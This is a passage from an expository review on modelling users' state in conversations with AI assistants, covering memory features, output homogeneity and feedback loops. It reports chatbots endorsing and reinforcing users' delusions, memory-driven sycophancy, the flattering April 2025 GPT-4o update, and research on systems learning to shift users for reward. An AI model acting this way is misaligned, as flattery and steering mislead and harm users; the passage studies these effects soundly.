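The response is whatever the modeller wants to predict, such as the user's agreement. The first line requires z to predict the response, and the second requires z to predict its own next value. Once z is known, rereading the conversation should not improve either prediction. A state must meet both requirements, because a state that always equals zero predicts itself perfectly but contains no information about the user.

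Chandra and colleagues' naive user meets the condition with one number, the odds she gives that vaccines are dangerous, because her next odds depend only on her present odds and the next report. That number isn't enough for their suspicious user. If two such users are both 50% sure that vaccines are dangerous, but one trusts the bot and the other thinks it is a flatterer, the same alarming report will move the first much further. The state must therefore also include what the user believes about the bot.

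A model needs a much larger state to represent a user who ignores repeated points. In the earlier example of twenty equally strong facts about vaccines, her odds can take only 21 values. But whether a given fact will change her odds depends on whether she has already heard it, so the state needs twenty yes-or-no entries, which have over a million combinations.

Keeping only the latest messages can also fail, as Sinha and Mahajan point out for controllers that remember a fixed window of past events. If a user mentioned a nut allergy thirty messages ago, an assistant that keeps only the last ten can't distinguish her from someone who can eat peanuts.

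### Two supporters of free school meals

Suppose Maya and Tom both rate a plan for free school meals at 70 out of 100. Maya likes it mainly because she thinks it is cheap to run, and Tom mainly because poor children won't be singled out by a separate queue. An assistant tells each of them that the plan will cost more than they thought.

Suppose each person's support for the plan is a weighted average of a cost score and a fairness score. Maya and Tom both start at 70 on each score. Maya gives cost a weight of 0.9, and Tom gives it 0.1. The argument lowers each person's cost score by 20 points, to 50.

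Maya: 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 70 = 52

Tom: 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 70 = 68

The same state and the same message led to different results, so the support rating alone is not enough to predict them. A model fitted to equal numbers of people like Maya and Tom would predict 60 for everyone, which is correct on average but eight points off for each person. Their earlier messages may well have revealed their reasons, but the rating does not record those reasons.

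The model works if the user's state has three numbers, the two scores and the weight on cost. Three numbers are no longer enough when someone asks whether school kitchens can cope, because this third consideration has its own score and weight. With k considerations, the state needs 2k − 1 numbers, and the modeller has to know the considerations in advance.

The same failure can distort comparisons between assistants. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, imagines users who ask for a routine email and either copy the draft or don't. They copy both generic and excellent drafts, so the record is the same. But users who got a generic draft ask for another routine email, while those who got an excellent one ask for something harder, such as a message raising a concern about their team's direction.

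In Li's example, 100 users try each of two models, and both models produce a usable first draft 90% of the time. The better model writes mostly excellent drafts, so its second round contains 80 difficult requests and 10 routine ones, and its success rate falls to 72.2%. The weaker model gets the reverse mix and scores 83.3%, although it is no better at routine emails and much worse at difficult ones. Li's general results assume that a user's next request depends only on the model's last reply. This is also an assumption about what a state has to include, and Li makes it to keep the mathematics manageable.

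### Why short vectors suit ratings

Ratings avoid most of these difficulties. A service with a million users and 10,000 films has ten billion possible ratings, but a model that gives each user and each film a vector of fifty numbers can represent them all with about fifty million numbers. This works when ratings follow shared patterns, for example when people who like one slasher film tend to like others. Many users rate the same film, so the model can learn the film's vector from their ratings. The model also only has to predict how much a viewer will like the film, so two viewers who like it equally for different reasons can share a vector without causing an error in that prediction.

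An assistant's message often has only one reader, so other people's reactions can't help work out which numbers should represent it. The rating model also ignores the reasons for a user's ratings, and in a conversation those reasons determine which argument will work.

### Recovering the tastes a viewer started with

Even for films, each showing changes the tastes that the next rating measures. Dean and Morgenstern prove that a modeller can still recover the viewer's initial tastes if the vectors of the films shown span the space, meaning that together they cover every direction of taste. The modeller must also know the films' vectors, the update rule and the step size, and the ratings must be exact.

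The two-number viewer shows how this works. The viewer rates the horror film 0.5, which reveals the horror entry but not the comedy entry. Since the vector has length one, the comedy entry could be 0.87 or −0.87, and more showings of the horror film would never settle which. So the system shows a comedy next, and the viewer rates it 0.844. This is a little below the original 0.866 because the horror film has already shifted the viewer's tastes. The modeller can undo the shift, because the first rating reveals how long the vector was before rescaling:

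length² = 1 + (2η + η²) × rating² = 1 + 0.21 × 0.25 = 1.0525

The length is 1.026, and 0.844 × 1.026 gives the original 0.866. Dean and Morgenstern prove only that starting points close to one another produce different ratings, and suggest searching for the right starting point step by step. If the ratings are exact, the length formula lets the modeller undo each rescaling in turn and solve ordinary linear equations for the initial tastes, wherever they lie.

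The method depends on the update rule being right. If the viewer instead follows mere exposure, with the same step size of 0.1 and no rescaling, the comedy rating is 0.78 and the calculation returns a comedy entry of 0.80. The recovered vector (0.5, 0.80) has length 0.94 instead of one, so the modeller could at least tell that something is wrong.

Noise is a harder problem, and Dean and Morgenstern leave an estimator that can handle it to future work. The more a system has changed its users, the harder it is to tell from their current reactions where they began. For example, if one viewer starts 60 degrees from the horror film and another starts 45 degrees away, their ratings differ by 0.21 at first but by only 0.02 after twenty showings of the film.

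These conditions mostly don't hold in conversation, because messages don't come with known vectors and nobody knows the rule. An assistant can ask users what they used to think, though they may misremember.

### What assistants keep about their users

Within a conversation, an assistant reads the text itself. As long as the whole conversation fits into what the model can read at once, the text includes everything the user said in it, so it can meet the condition even when a short vector doesn't. The text doesn't include what the user left unsaid or heard elsewhere, and it grows with every message.

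To remember users across conversations, commercial assistants rely mainly on written notes and summaries. ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, kept a list of saved facts and usually added to it only on a strong cue, such as being told to remember a trip. According to OpenAI's June 2026 post *Dreaming*, these notes became outdated. In 2025 the company added a background process that draws on past chats, and the 2026 version combines many conversations into one regularly updated account of the user. After a trip, for example, it should change "You're going to Singapore in July" to say that the user went.

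OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists other possible sources, including the user's own standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but the summary may omit details, and ChatGPT doesn't search the user's history for every reply. Claude also saves details by itself or on request, and each project has its own memory and summary. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says that Claude never stores information about certain topics, such as criminal history and immigration status.

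A written summary can include the reason for a user's view, which a rating can't. The short summary "Backs free school meals because no child is singled out" is enough to predict that Tom will dismiss the argument about cost. A summary that records only "backs free school meals" is not enough, and neither is a rating of 70.

For the condition, the state includes both the visible summary and the chats and other sources behind it. ChatGPT's background process can return to old chats, so the next summary may depend on something the current one left out. This state is much more than a few numbers.

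Some research systems are closer to the film model, such as Hao and colleagues' assistant, which has two vectors for each user. If the person's reasons matter, a personal reward model like the one in Carroll and colleagues' therapy example has the same limits as any model of ratings.

OpenAI evaluates ChatGPT's memory by whether it carries facts forward, follows stated preferences and stays current as time passes. A summary of the user could do well on all three without predicting how they would react to an argument, because remembering that someone is vegetarian is much easier than predicting what would change their mind.

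### Four running totals for a delusional conversation

The best evidence that a few numbers can track people in real conversations comes from *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta et al., 2026), which fitted a small model to chat logs from 19 people, containing 390,447 messages. Most of the 19 came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. A language model labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, meaning an apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible. It flagged 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots'.

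The state consists of four running totals, one for each way in which an earlier delusional message might influence a later one. The chatbot can influence the user, the user can influence the chatbot, and each can influence their own later messages. Each total z starts at zero in every conversation and changes once per message by the speaker whose behaviour it helps to predict:

new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + number of new delusional messages from the source)

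The decay rate λ (lambda) sets how fast old messages stop mattering. The model then multiplies each total by a strength β (beta) and adds it to a baseline α (alpha). For the user this gives

log-odds of a delusional message = α + β × z(chatbot to user) + β × z(user to self)

where each total has its own β. The chatbot has an equation of the same form. The whole model has 16 population parameters: an average strength, a spread of strengths across people and a decay rate for each of the four pathways, plus an average and a spread for each speaker's baseline.

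To test whether the chatbot influences the user, Mehta and colleagues refitted the model without that pathway, so that users could influence themselves and the chatbot but the chatbot could not influence them. This one-way version fitted worse, with a log-likelihood of −130,193 against −128,699 for the full model. The likelihood-ratio statistic was 2,988 for three extra parameters, when about 8 would have been enough for conventional significance. But with some 181,000 user messages, even a modest effect produces a huge statistic. On average, the full model assigned a probability to what the user actually did that was about 0.8% higher per message, in relative terms.

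The next table gives the estimates, with half-lives measured in messages sent by the receiving speaker. The figures for the next message and for all later messages are calculated from the average strengths and decay rates.

| Pathway | Strength β | Half-life (messages) | Rise in log-odds at the next message | Total rise over all later messages | Average influence in the chats (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
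| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.9 | 0.38 |
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 0.24 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 3.0 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to self | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 4.0 | 1.09 |

The user's influence on the chatbot has a strength of 5.68, four and a half times that of the chatbot's influence on the user, but most of it decays before the next message. At that message, a delusional remark from the user multiplies the chatbot's odds of endorsing a delusion by about 3.5, while a delusional reply from the chatbot multiplies the user's odds by about 1.7. By the third message, the chatbot's influence on the user is the larger of the two.

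The chatbot's influence on itself was the strongest pathway. Averaged over the chats, it raised the log-odds by 1.09, roughly tripling the odds. It multiplied the odds by more than seven for about a quarter of chatbot messages, while the user's influence on themselves did so for 3% of user messages. Influence also built up and outlasted any single message, because new delusional messages arrived before the effects of earlier ones had faded. The chatbot's self-influence tended to stay high for 17 of its messages, compared with 10 for the user's.

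With the average parameters, once both the user and the chatbot have become delusional, the chatbot's next message endorses a delusion about 95% of the time and the user's about 72% of the time. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after a bad reply, as well as whether it avoids one. The film model has no counterpart to this effect of a chatbot's earlier replies on its later ones, because a film stays the same however often the system shows it.

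### How far the delusion model goes

In the model, delusional replies help predict the user's later messages beyond what the model's summary of the user's own history predicts, but this doesn't prove that the replies cause those messages. Something the model doesn't include, such as a run of sleepless nights, could affect the conversation. The summary of the user's history may also be too crude, because the model assumes that the influence of old messages fades at one constant rate. If that influence lasts longer than the model assumes, the chatbot's replies, which partly echo those messages, could supply the missing history and so look like a cause. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of problem and note that an experiment designed to provoke delusions would be unethical.

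The totals also return to zero when a conversation ends, so the model can't represent a conviction that grows over weeks. Someone who logs off convinced that they have awakened a sentient machine starts the next conversation at their usual baseline. The model counts endorsements but has no separate term for the chatbot's disagreement. The labels are rough, since human raters agreed with the program on only about two thirds of the user messages it flagged, and a message can endorse an idea that its writer privately doubts.

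Mehta and colleagues compared the four totals only with a simpler model, so they showed that the fourth total helps but not that four are enough. To test whether four are enough, one would add something from the rest of the conversation, such as the subject of the delusion or the user's stated reasons, and see whether the predictions improve.

The model does show that a small state can be useful when the researcher chooses one outcome in advance and has a long series of observations of it. A small state should also be useful for a single attitude on a narrow topic, if people hold it for similar reasons or the messages all make the same point. In the school-meals example, one number would be enough if everyone weighed cost and fairness as Maya does. It might also be enough for estimating an average effect, where the errors for Maya and Tom cancel.

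A small state predicts a user's responses poorly when their reasons determine which arguments persuade them, or when the conversation turns to something the modeller didn't plan for. If Maya asks about rent control next, her scores for school meals give the model no starting value. An assistant that has read her earlier messages might guess that she'll ask what rent control costs.

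## Which options a user can reach when answers are generated

An assistant that expects Maya to ask what rent control costs may write mostly about cost. She would then hear less about its effect on people who are looking for a flat, though she might have got that too if she had asked. Recommender researchers have studied the same issue for films and articles. In *Recommendations and User Agency*, Dean and colleagues call an item reachable for a user if some permitted change to the user's ratings would make the system recommend it. They write this as an optimisation problem:

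find the lowest-cost ratings r such that the system permits r and, given r, recommends the item

Some systems let users edit all their old ratings, while others only let them rate the latest recommendations. If no r would get an item recommended, the item is out of reach. If every r that would is very far from the ratings that the user has given or would probably give, the user could get the item but probably never will.

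### A film that no rating can bring up

Suppose a catalogue has four films, each described by one number for horror and one for comedy: a horror film (1, 0), a comedy (0, 1), a documentary (0, 0) and a horror-comedy (0.4, 0.4). The system estimates a preference vector (a, b) from the user's ratings, then recommends the film with the highest inner product. The four inner products are a, b, 0 and 0.4a + 0.4b.

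The horror-comedy's score is 0.4 times the horror film's score, plus 0.4 times the comedy's, plus 0.2 times the documentary's. This is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the highest of those three scores, and the horror-comedy never ranks first while the other films are available, whatever ratings the user gives.

Dean and colleagues prove the general version. If the films are points on a sheet of paper with a rubber band stretched around them, a system that recommends one film at a time can recommend only those at the corners of the band, and the horror-comedy lies inside it. A film can lie inside the band because real systems let the vectors differ in length. If every film had a vector of length one, as in the film model, each would be the best match for a viewer whose tastes had the same vector.

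They also checked models trained on 10 million ratings of 10,681 films. For users who had seen fewer than 100 films, they could confirm that about 60% of the films were reachable when a model described each film by 16 numbers, and about 99% when it used 256 or 512. Their check can miss reachable films, so both figures are minimums. The films that failed the check tended to have fewer and lower ratings.

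### An answer that matches exactly

If an assistant can write an answer whose vector equals the user's own, then q = p, and the film model's update becomes

p′ = p + η (p·p) p = (1 + η) p

because p·p = 1 for a vector of length one. Rescaling divides by 1 + η and gives back p. The user likes the answer as much as the model allows, and their tastes stay where they were. Mere exposure leads to the same result, since p + γ (p − p) = p.

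The mode collapse that Dean and Morgenstern describe therefore comes from the finite catalogue, which may contain no exact match. If every viewer had a film that exactly matched their tastes, nobody's tastes would change. This result holds for tastes in these two models, but Chandra and colleagues' Bayesian user would still change, because a report that agrees with her makes her more confident.

### A narrow range of answers

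An assistant that could write anything may still write only within a habitual range. In this example, horror is again at 0 degrees and comedy at 90, but the assistant writes only mixtures between 30 and 60 degrees and always chooses the one closest to the user. The table shows where the five viewers from the mode-collapse example end up under biased assimilation.

| Viewer starts at | Two films, at 0° and 90° | Any answer from 30° to 60° | One habitual answer, at 45° |
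|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0° | 30° | 45° |
| 25° | 0° | 30° | 45° |
| 40° | 0° | 40° | 45° |
| 50° | 90° | 50° | 45° |
| 70° | 90° | 60° | 45° |

Viewers inside the range get an exact match and don't move. Viewers outside it move to the nearest edge at the speed given by the tangent formula. With a step size of 0.1, the viewer at 10 degrees reaches 22 degrees after ten rounds and 27 after twenty. The viewers at 10 and 25 degrees end up with identical tastes, so mode collapse recurs at the edge of the range. With a single habitual answer, all viewers end up at the same point, which leaves less variety than the two-film catalogue did.

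Mixing answers at random helped in the film model, but it doesn't help the viewer at 10 degrees, because every answer between 30 and 60 degrees moves this viewer in the same direction.

### Formal and practical reach

When the definition of reachability is applied to an assistant, the prompts a user can type take the place of ratings, so an answer is formally reachable if some prompt produces it. Nearly every answer meets this definition, since a user can type out the answer and ask the assistant to repeat it. The main exceptions are answers the assistant refuses to give, which are the closest equivalent to films missing from a recommender's catalogue.

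A user who can dictate the answer doesn't need the assistant, however. For everyone else, what matters is practical reach, the chance that they will get the answer given what they are likely to ask:

practical reach = sum over all prompts of (chance that the user writes the prompt) × (chance that the assistant then gives the answer)

The first factor is low when an idea has never occurred to the user. Defaults lower the second factor for other answers by making one kind of answer much more common. A refusal can reduce the second factor to zero for a particular prompt, and a remembered profile can change it for all prompts. If the profile is out of date, the user may get answers suited to preferences they no longer have. The models tested in HorizonBench often chose outdated preferences, so they would be prone to this.

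### How narrow the answers are

The best-known evidence on defaults comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and had each model answer each one 50 times. They then scored how similar the answers were with an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that texts with similar content get similar vectors. The score is the same cosine used for films, where 1 means identical.

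For 79% of requests, answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company produced the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success.

These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues used the similarity between answers to different requests, which is close to zero because such answers share no topic. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter baseline, the similarity between answers to the same request that express different ideas.

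| Pairs of answers | Share with a similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Different requests | About 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas | 20% or 32%, depending on how one sorts the ideas |
| Same request, all pairs | 61% |

Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question in the same register. The remaining gap is only a factor of two or three. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* also treats the comparison with different requests more cautiously, describing it as a reference for the scale and not a matched baseline.

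Schaeffer and colleagues also sorted metaphors by content. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. These shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. Another 33 comparisons were rarer, such as a shadow, which appeared in 7 of the 750. Time was one of the least varied of their twelve topics, so its default metaphor is stronger than is typical.

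The shadow metaphor illustrates the difference between the two kinds of reach. A user who would like it best can formally reach it, since asking for it by name should be enough. But if 2% of users think to ask for it and the rest send the plain request, the chance of getting it is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.009, or about 3%. A user who sends the plain request ten times has about a 9% chance of getting it. The odds may be worse for users of a single model, because most of the rare metaphors came from five models that tend to answer with a menu of options.

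Preference training may be one reason for strong defaults. In the position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that such training suits an average user who may not exist. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, the model learns to be direct with everyone.

Different wording can weaken a default. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other prompts, including one that told the model to act as a poet who avoids clichés. Under the strongest prompts, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and that increase could be due to chance. They also could classify fewer of the answers. Developers could build such wording into their products so that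 users wouldn't have to think of it.

Nobody in this dispute has measured how much people's own answers would vary. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that often does the same may be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### Whether users' writing converges

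A narrow range of answers matters more if it changes what users write. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 randomly chosen participants access to GPT-4o-mini. Among the 27 who relied on it heavily, the share of essays that took neither side was 68.9% higher than among people without access. This is a relative increase, so a rise from 30% to about 51%, for example, would be the same size.

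The comparison is weaker than the random assignment suggests, because only access was assigned at random and participants chose how heavily to use the model. People without a firm view on money may be more likely both to let the model write for them and to end up with a neutral essay. Abdulhai and colleagues also had another language model judge each essay's stance, and a neutral essay doesn't show that its writer has become neutral.

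Their second test avoids self-selection. It uses 86 students' essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT, along with an expert's comments and the students' own revisions. Three language models revised the same drafts using the same comments. The students' revisions were small and went in different directions. The models made larger changes that went in much the same direction, even when told to make minimal edits. Those minimal edits cut pronoun use by 31% to 56%, so the essays sounded less personal.

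Asking for a grammar check sometimes also changed the argument. One student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because their advantages didn't outweigh their drawbacks. After the edit, the essay said that America wasn't ready until it could introduce them efficiently. The student had asked for less than the default edit but still got part of it. It is less clear how often this happens, because the embedding used to measure change responds to wording as well as meaning.

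The closest evidence on opinions is Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, in which a short chat with an ordinary assistant brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together. The experiment does not show whether the effect lasts or builds up.

### Separate styles for separate users

Personalisation might prevent this convergence. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model a writer's style as a list of how often they use each linguistic feature, such as a favourite phrase or sentence pattern. Each round of assistance changes the style:

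new style = (1 − α) × old style + α × [(1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × assistant's style]

Here α (alpha) sets how fast the writer adapts and λ (lambda) sets how strongly they conform to the assistant. If everybody uses the same assistant, each writer settles at the mixture in square brackets. The difference between any two writers shrinks to 1 − λ times the difference between their preferred styles. With λ = 0.6, 40% of that difference remains. If developers retrain the shared assistant on what the writers produce, the common style moves but this percentage stays the same, provided everyone conforms equally.

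A personalised assistant also learns from the individual writer. Let ρ (rho) be the weight on that writer's own text when the assistant updates, with the rest of the weight on the whole population's. Then

share of the difference that remains = (1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ)

With λ = 0.6, the share is 40% at ρ = 0, 67% at ρ = 2/3 and 100% at ρ = 1. Each writer and their assistant settle into their own equilibrium. At ρ = 1, the assistant ends up with exactly the writer's preferred style. The film model also produces an exact match, but through a different mechanism.

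The result depends on each writer having a preferred style that never changes. If years of assistance changed what people liked, the difference would be smaller. Thejaswi and colleagues also model only style, not ideas or opinions, and they test the model only on synthetic data.

Personalisation can also preserve variety across a population while leaving each person with few options within practical reach. Two writers in separate equilibria may write quite differently while each sees little except their own style in the assistant's output.

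### Asking for something else

A user who dislikes an answer can always ask for another. The essay experiment provides a little evidence about whether users do. Of the 55 people with access, 28 had the assistant write little or none of their essay, including 12 who refused to let it generate any. The light users' essays resembled those of people with no access. About half the group thus avoided the default by doing most of the writing themselves, which fits Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' account of recommenders, in which people with a choice often ignore what a system shows them.

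The other half took much of their text from the assistant. They rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than the control group did, but they were about as satisfied. Satisfied users have little reason to ask again. However, the study covered only a single essay by paid participants, and it counted who relied on the assistant rather than who asked it for a different answer.

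Some users may also know about the alternatives and still have good reason to keep the default. Thejaswi and colleagues let writers choose λ in a second part of their model. Writers gain from using a standard style that readers find easy, lose by departing from their own style, and gain from standing out. Each writer's distinctiveness also helps the others stand out, but no writer considers that benefit. If ease of reading has three times the weight of each of the other two motives, every writer chooses λ = 0.67, although 0.5 would be best for the group.

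*Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure whether users of a recommender can get different content by asking for it. A language model played 200 users over eight rounds, first with instructions to explore beyond their tastes and then with instructions to rely on the recommender. The score divides the number of categories shown to the exploring users by the number shown to the same users when passive, then averages over rounds. A low score means that exploring does little to widen the range of categories users see.

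On film data, an accurate recommender scored 1.24 and one that picked films at random scored 1.35. Feng and colleagues conclude that accurate recommenders are harder to escape. But the score for random picks is odd, because a random recommender ignores what users do, so exploring should make no difference and the score should be about 1. The explorers had the highest activity setting, so they probably saw more categories because they looked at more pages. If so, the score partly measures how much people browse.

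Feng and colleagues also report that replacing up to 30% of the recommendations with random ones lowered the score slightly, which they call counter-intuitive. This could happen because the score is a ratio. If explorers see ten categories and passive users see eight, the score is 1.25. If random items add two categories for each group, the score falls to 12/10 = 1.2, although both groups now see more categories. Anyone who uses such a ratio should also report the two counts.

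### Measuring practical reach

The only restriction that doesn't carry over to assistants is absence from a catalogue. The closest equivalent to the horror-comedy, which no rating could bring up, is an answer that an assistant refuses to give. Defaults and narrow ranges do carry over, because the derivation requires only that a system keep giving answers from one part of the space. There is good evidence that assistants have strong defaults, but it is still unknown how often these defaults keep people from something they would have preferred.

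An experiment could measure practical reach directly. Researchers would first collect a wide pool of answers, from both people and models, to an open-ended request such as one for retirement speech ideas. They would then randomly assign participants to work with an assistant as usual, work with it under instructions to look for alternatives, or work alone. Afterwards, each participant would pick a favourite from the pool. Practical reach would be the share of participants whose favourite, or something close to it, had come up in their conversation.

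If favourites seldom come up in ordinary use but often do for people told to explore, the obstacle is that users don't ask. If they seldom come up for either group, the assistant's range is too narrow. If they usually come up for both, defaults do little harm on this kind of task. Logs of the ordinary group would show how often people ask for alternatives without being told to. Repeating the task for several months, with memory switched on for half the participants, would show whether remembered profiles narrow the range further. The group working alone would provide the missing human comparison, as long as the researchers can ensure that its members do work alone.

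## Where the feedback loop closes when model weights are fixed

Recommenders like the one Lankireddy and colleagues analyse keep learning about their users, while a deployed assistant's weights normally stay fixed. A system that never learns can still form a feedback loop, as long as its output depends on the user and changes what the user does next.

Suppose a user's support for a policy is a number between −10 and 10. An assistant with fixed weights always replies with a message as strong as her current support, and each message moves her by a tenth of its strength:

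new support = old support + 0.1 × old support = 1.1 × old support

After ten exchanges, a user who starts at 2 is at 5.2 and one who starts at −2 is at −5.2, although the assistant's rule for replying never changed. If a radio programme instead broadcast a message of strength 2 to everybody, the first user would be at 4 after ten programmes and the second at 0. The gap between them would still be 4, whereas the assistant widened it to 10.4. A fixed rule can also shrink the gap. If the assistant always argued against the user's position with the same strength, the first user would be at 0.7 after ten exchanges and the second at −0.7.

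Li describes a conversation similarly, with one function for the user's next prompt and another for the model's next reply, so an early experience can affect everything that follows. To keep the analysis to a single conversation, Li leaves out the possibility that users adapt between conversations. An assistant's feedback loop can also close outside the conversation, and the main difference is how long the system takes to respond.

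| Channel | When the system responds | What it needs | Whose behaviour affects the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | At the next message | The model reads the conversation so far | The user's own |
| Persistent memory | In a later conversation, perhaps months on | The assistant stores something about the user and uses it again | The user's own |
| User feedback in training | At a later model update, often weeks or months on | The developer trains on users' reactions | Everyone who gave feedback |
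| AI-written text that returns | As soon as other people read it, or when a developer trains on it | People publish or repeat what an AI wrote | Mostly other people's |

### Conversation and memory

Even with fixed weights, a model's opinions can change within a session. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* that models' stated beliefs shifted as they talked and read more. When models had to choose between tools that implied different beliefs, their choices shifted in line with their stated beliefs. A long conversation can therefore change both the user and the model, but only the user keeps the change after it ends.

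*AI Psychosis* (2026) measured how strongly users' messages expressed delusion-related ideas. It reports that the score rose over successive turns when replies agreed with or elaborated on what the user had said, which can happen within one conversation. The rise was stronger for themes that involve interpreting events, such as threats or the user's special importance, than for themes about raw experience.

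Persistent memory extends the loop beyond a single conversation. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which users express plausible misconceptions about science, medicine and morality. They tested three memory systems with five families of models and found more sycophancy with memory in every condition, at rates up to 40% higher than when the model had the conversation itself in context. They mainly blame the step that extracts memories, which keeps snippets of what the user said and drops the parts of the conversation that corrected it. If a user says that antibiotics cure flu and then accepts the assistant's correction, the stored note may contain only the mistake.

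*PersistBench* (2026) tested what happens when a model's stored notes about a user contain clearly false or extreme views. The new questions were objective and never asked for an answer from the user's point of view, but models still mirrored the stored views. Some deferred to expertise the user had claimed, even when the user's opinion was plainly wrong.

Both benchmarks test only the assistant's half of the loop, since neither measures whether a person's belief grows stronger after the assistant mirrors it. Users may also find it hard to interrupt a loop that runs through memory. As Li and colleagues point out, a user sees the conversation but may not see the stored profile that shaped it. Clearing the profile may not end the influence, because the user still remembers past conversations. In the five-day trial of relationship advice, people grew closer to an assistant that stored nothing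 from one day to the next.

### Amplifying a view and learning to steer

An assistant that repeats a user's opinion may strengthen it without having learned that doing so is rewarded. Learning to change users requires training in which the change earns reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines this difference in recommenders, where a system that predicts clicks can become more accurate by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. It can happen because individual users change their interests, or because some kinds of user leave while others stay.

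Such a shift can be desirable. A collision warning that works prevents some of the crashes it predicts. Krueger and colleagues are concerned with systems that improve their scores through a shift their designers did not intend. They call an incentive for a behaviour "present" if the behaviour would raise the score, and "revealed" if the learner would pick it up given enough capacity and training. An incentive can be present but hidden, for instance when a model trains only on a fixed set of past conversations and so gets no data on how its own replies affect people.

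They showed with a small game that a change in the training procedure can reveal a hidden incentive. An agent plays round after round against its own previous move. Cooperating costs half a point now and adds one point to the next round, so an agent that always cooperates does better over time than one that never does. A learner that counts only the present reward should refuse to cooperate, and the basic version almost always did. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. Each one still learned from its immediate reward, but the selection among them favoured those whose past moves were paying off. (Another short-sighted method, Q-learning, cooperated in three of five runs without any outer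 loop.)

Their simulated news recommender separates the two effects. In the simulation, interest in a topic always rises when the recommender puts an article on it at the top, so users' interests drift whatever the training method. Adding the outer loop made the drift faster and larger, but only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. Below that, the outer loop was associated with less drift, so a recommender apparently had to be fairly accurate before it could exploit the incentive.

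Krueger and colleagues also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner that changes its users doesn't benefit from the change. This worked in the small games but failed in the recommender simulation. Developers of assistants could similarly reassign users to different candidate models every day, but the failure in the simulation is a reason to test this remedy before relying on it.

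Developers can also make an assistant steer people without any such training. In the political persuasion experiments, the prompt specified which position the model should argue for. Without such an instruction, the most likely source of learned steering is user feedback in training, which is where it appeared in Williams and Carroll's simulations.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how user feedback helped change a model used by hundreds of millions of people. To update a model, OpenAI starts with a pre-trained model, trains it on examples of ideal answers, and then uses reinforcement learning with rewards from several sources. In the year after GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, or about one every ten weeks.

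The April 2025 update to ChatGPT added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its replies, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

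OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had seen that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The failure had passed through several checks. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it required for a launch tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI let that result outweigh the testers' doubts. Such a trial is a mild version of Krueger and colleagues' outer loop. Even if no step of training rewards influence on users, a developer that keeps choosing the candidate users rate highest may select for that influence. The resemblance is loose, because population-based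 training repeats its selection many times, while a company launches only a few models a year.

The episode is good evidence that users influence the model. It is weaker evidence about the role of ratings, since OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment and had changed several things at once. It provides no evidence about the model's influence on users, because nobody reported whether the flattering model made users want more flattery. OpenAI also withdrew that version within days, presumably before its ratings could be used to train a successor.

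This loop also differs from a recommender's in that one user's thumbs-up has a tiny effect on the next model, which goes to everyone. If most raters like agreement, even people who never rated anything get a more agreeable assistant.

OpenAI continued to use ratings. It said user feedback remained critical to its decisions but that it was responsible for interpreting that feedback correctly. It promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier statement about the rollback, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should penalise flattery that people tire of, but it could also reward influence that takes time to work, as the argument about optimisation horizons showed.

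### Text that returns through other people

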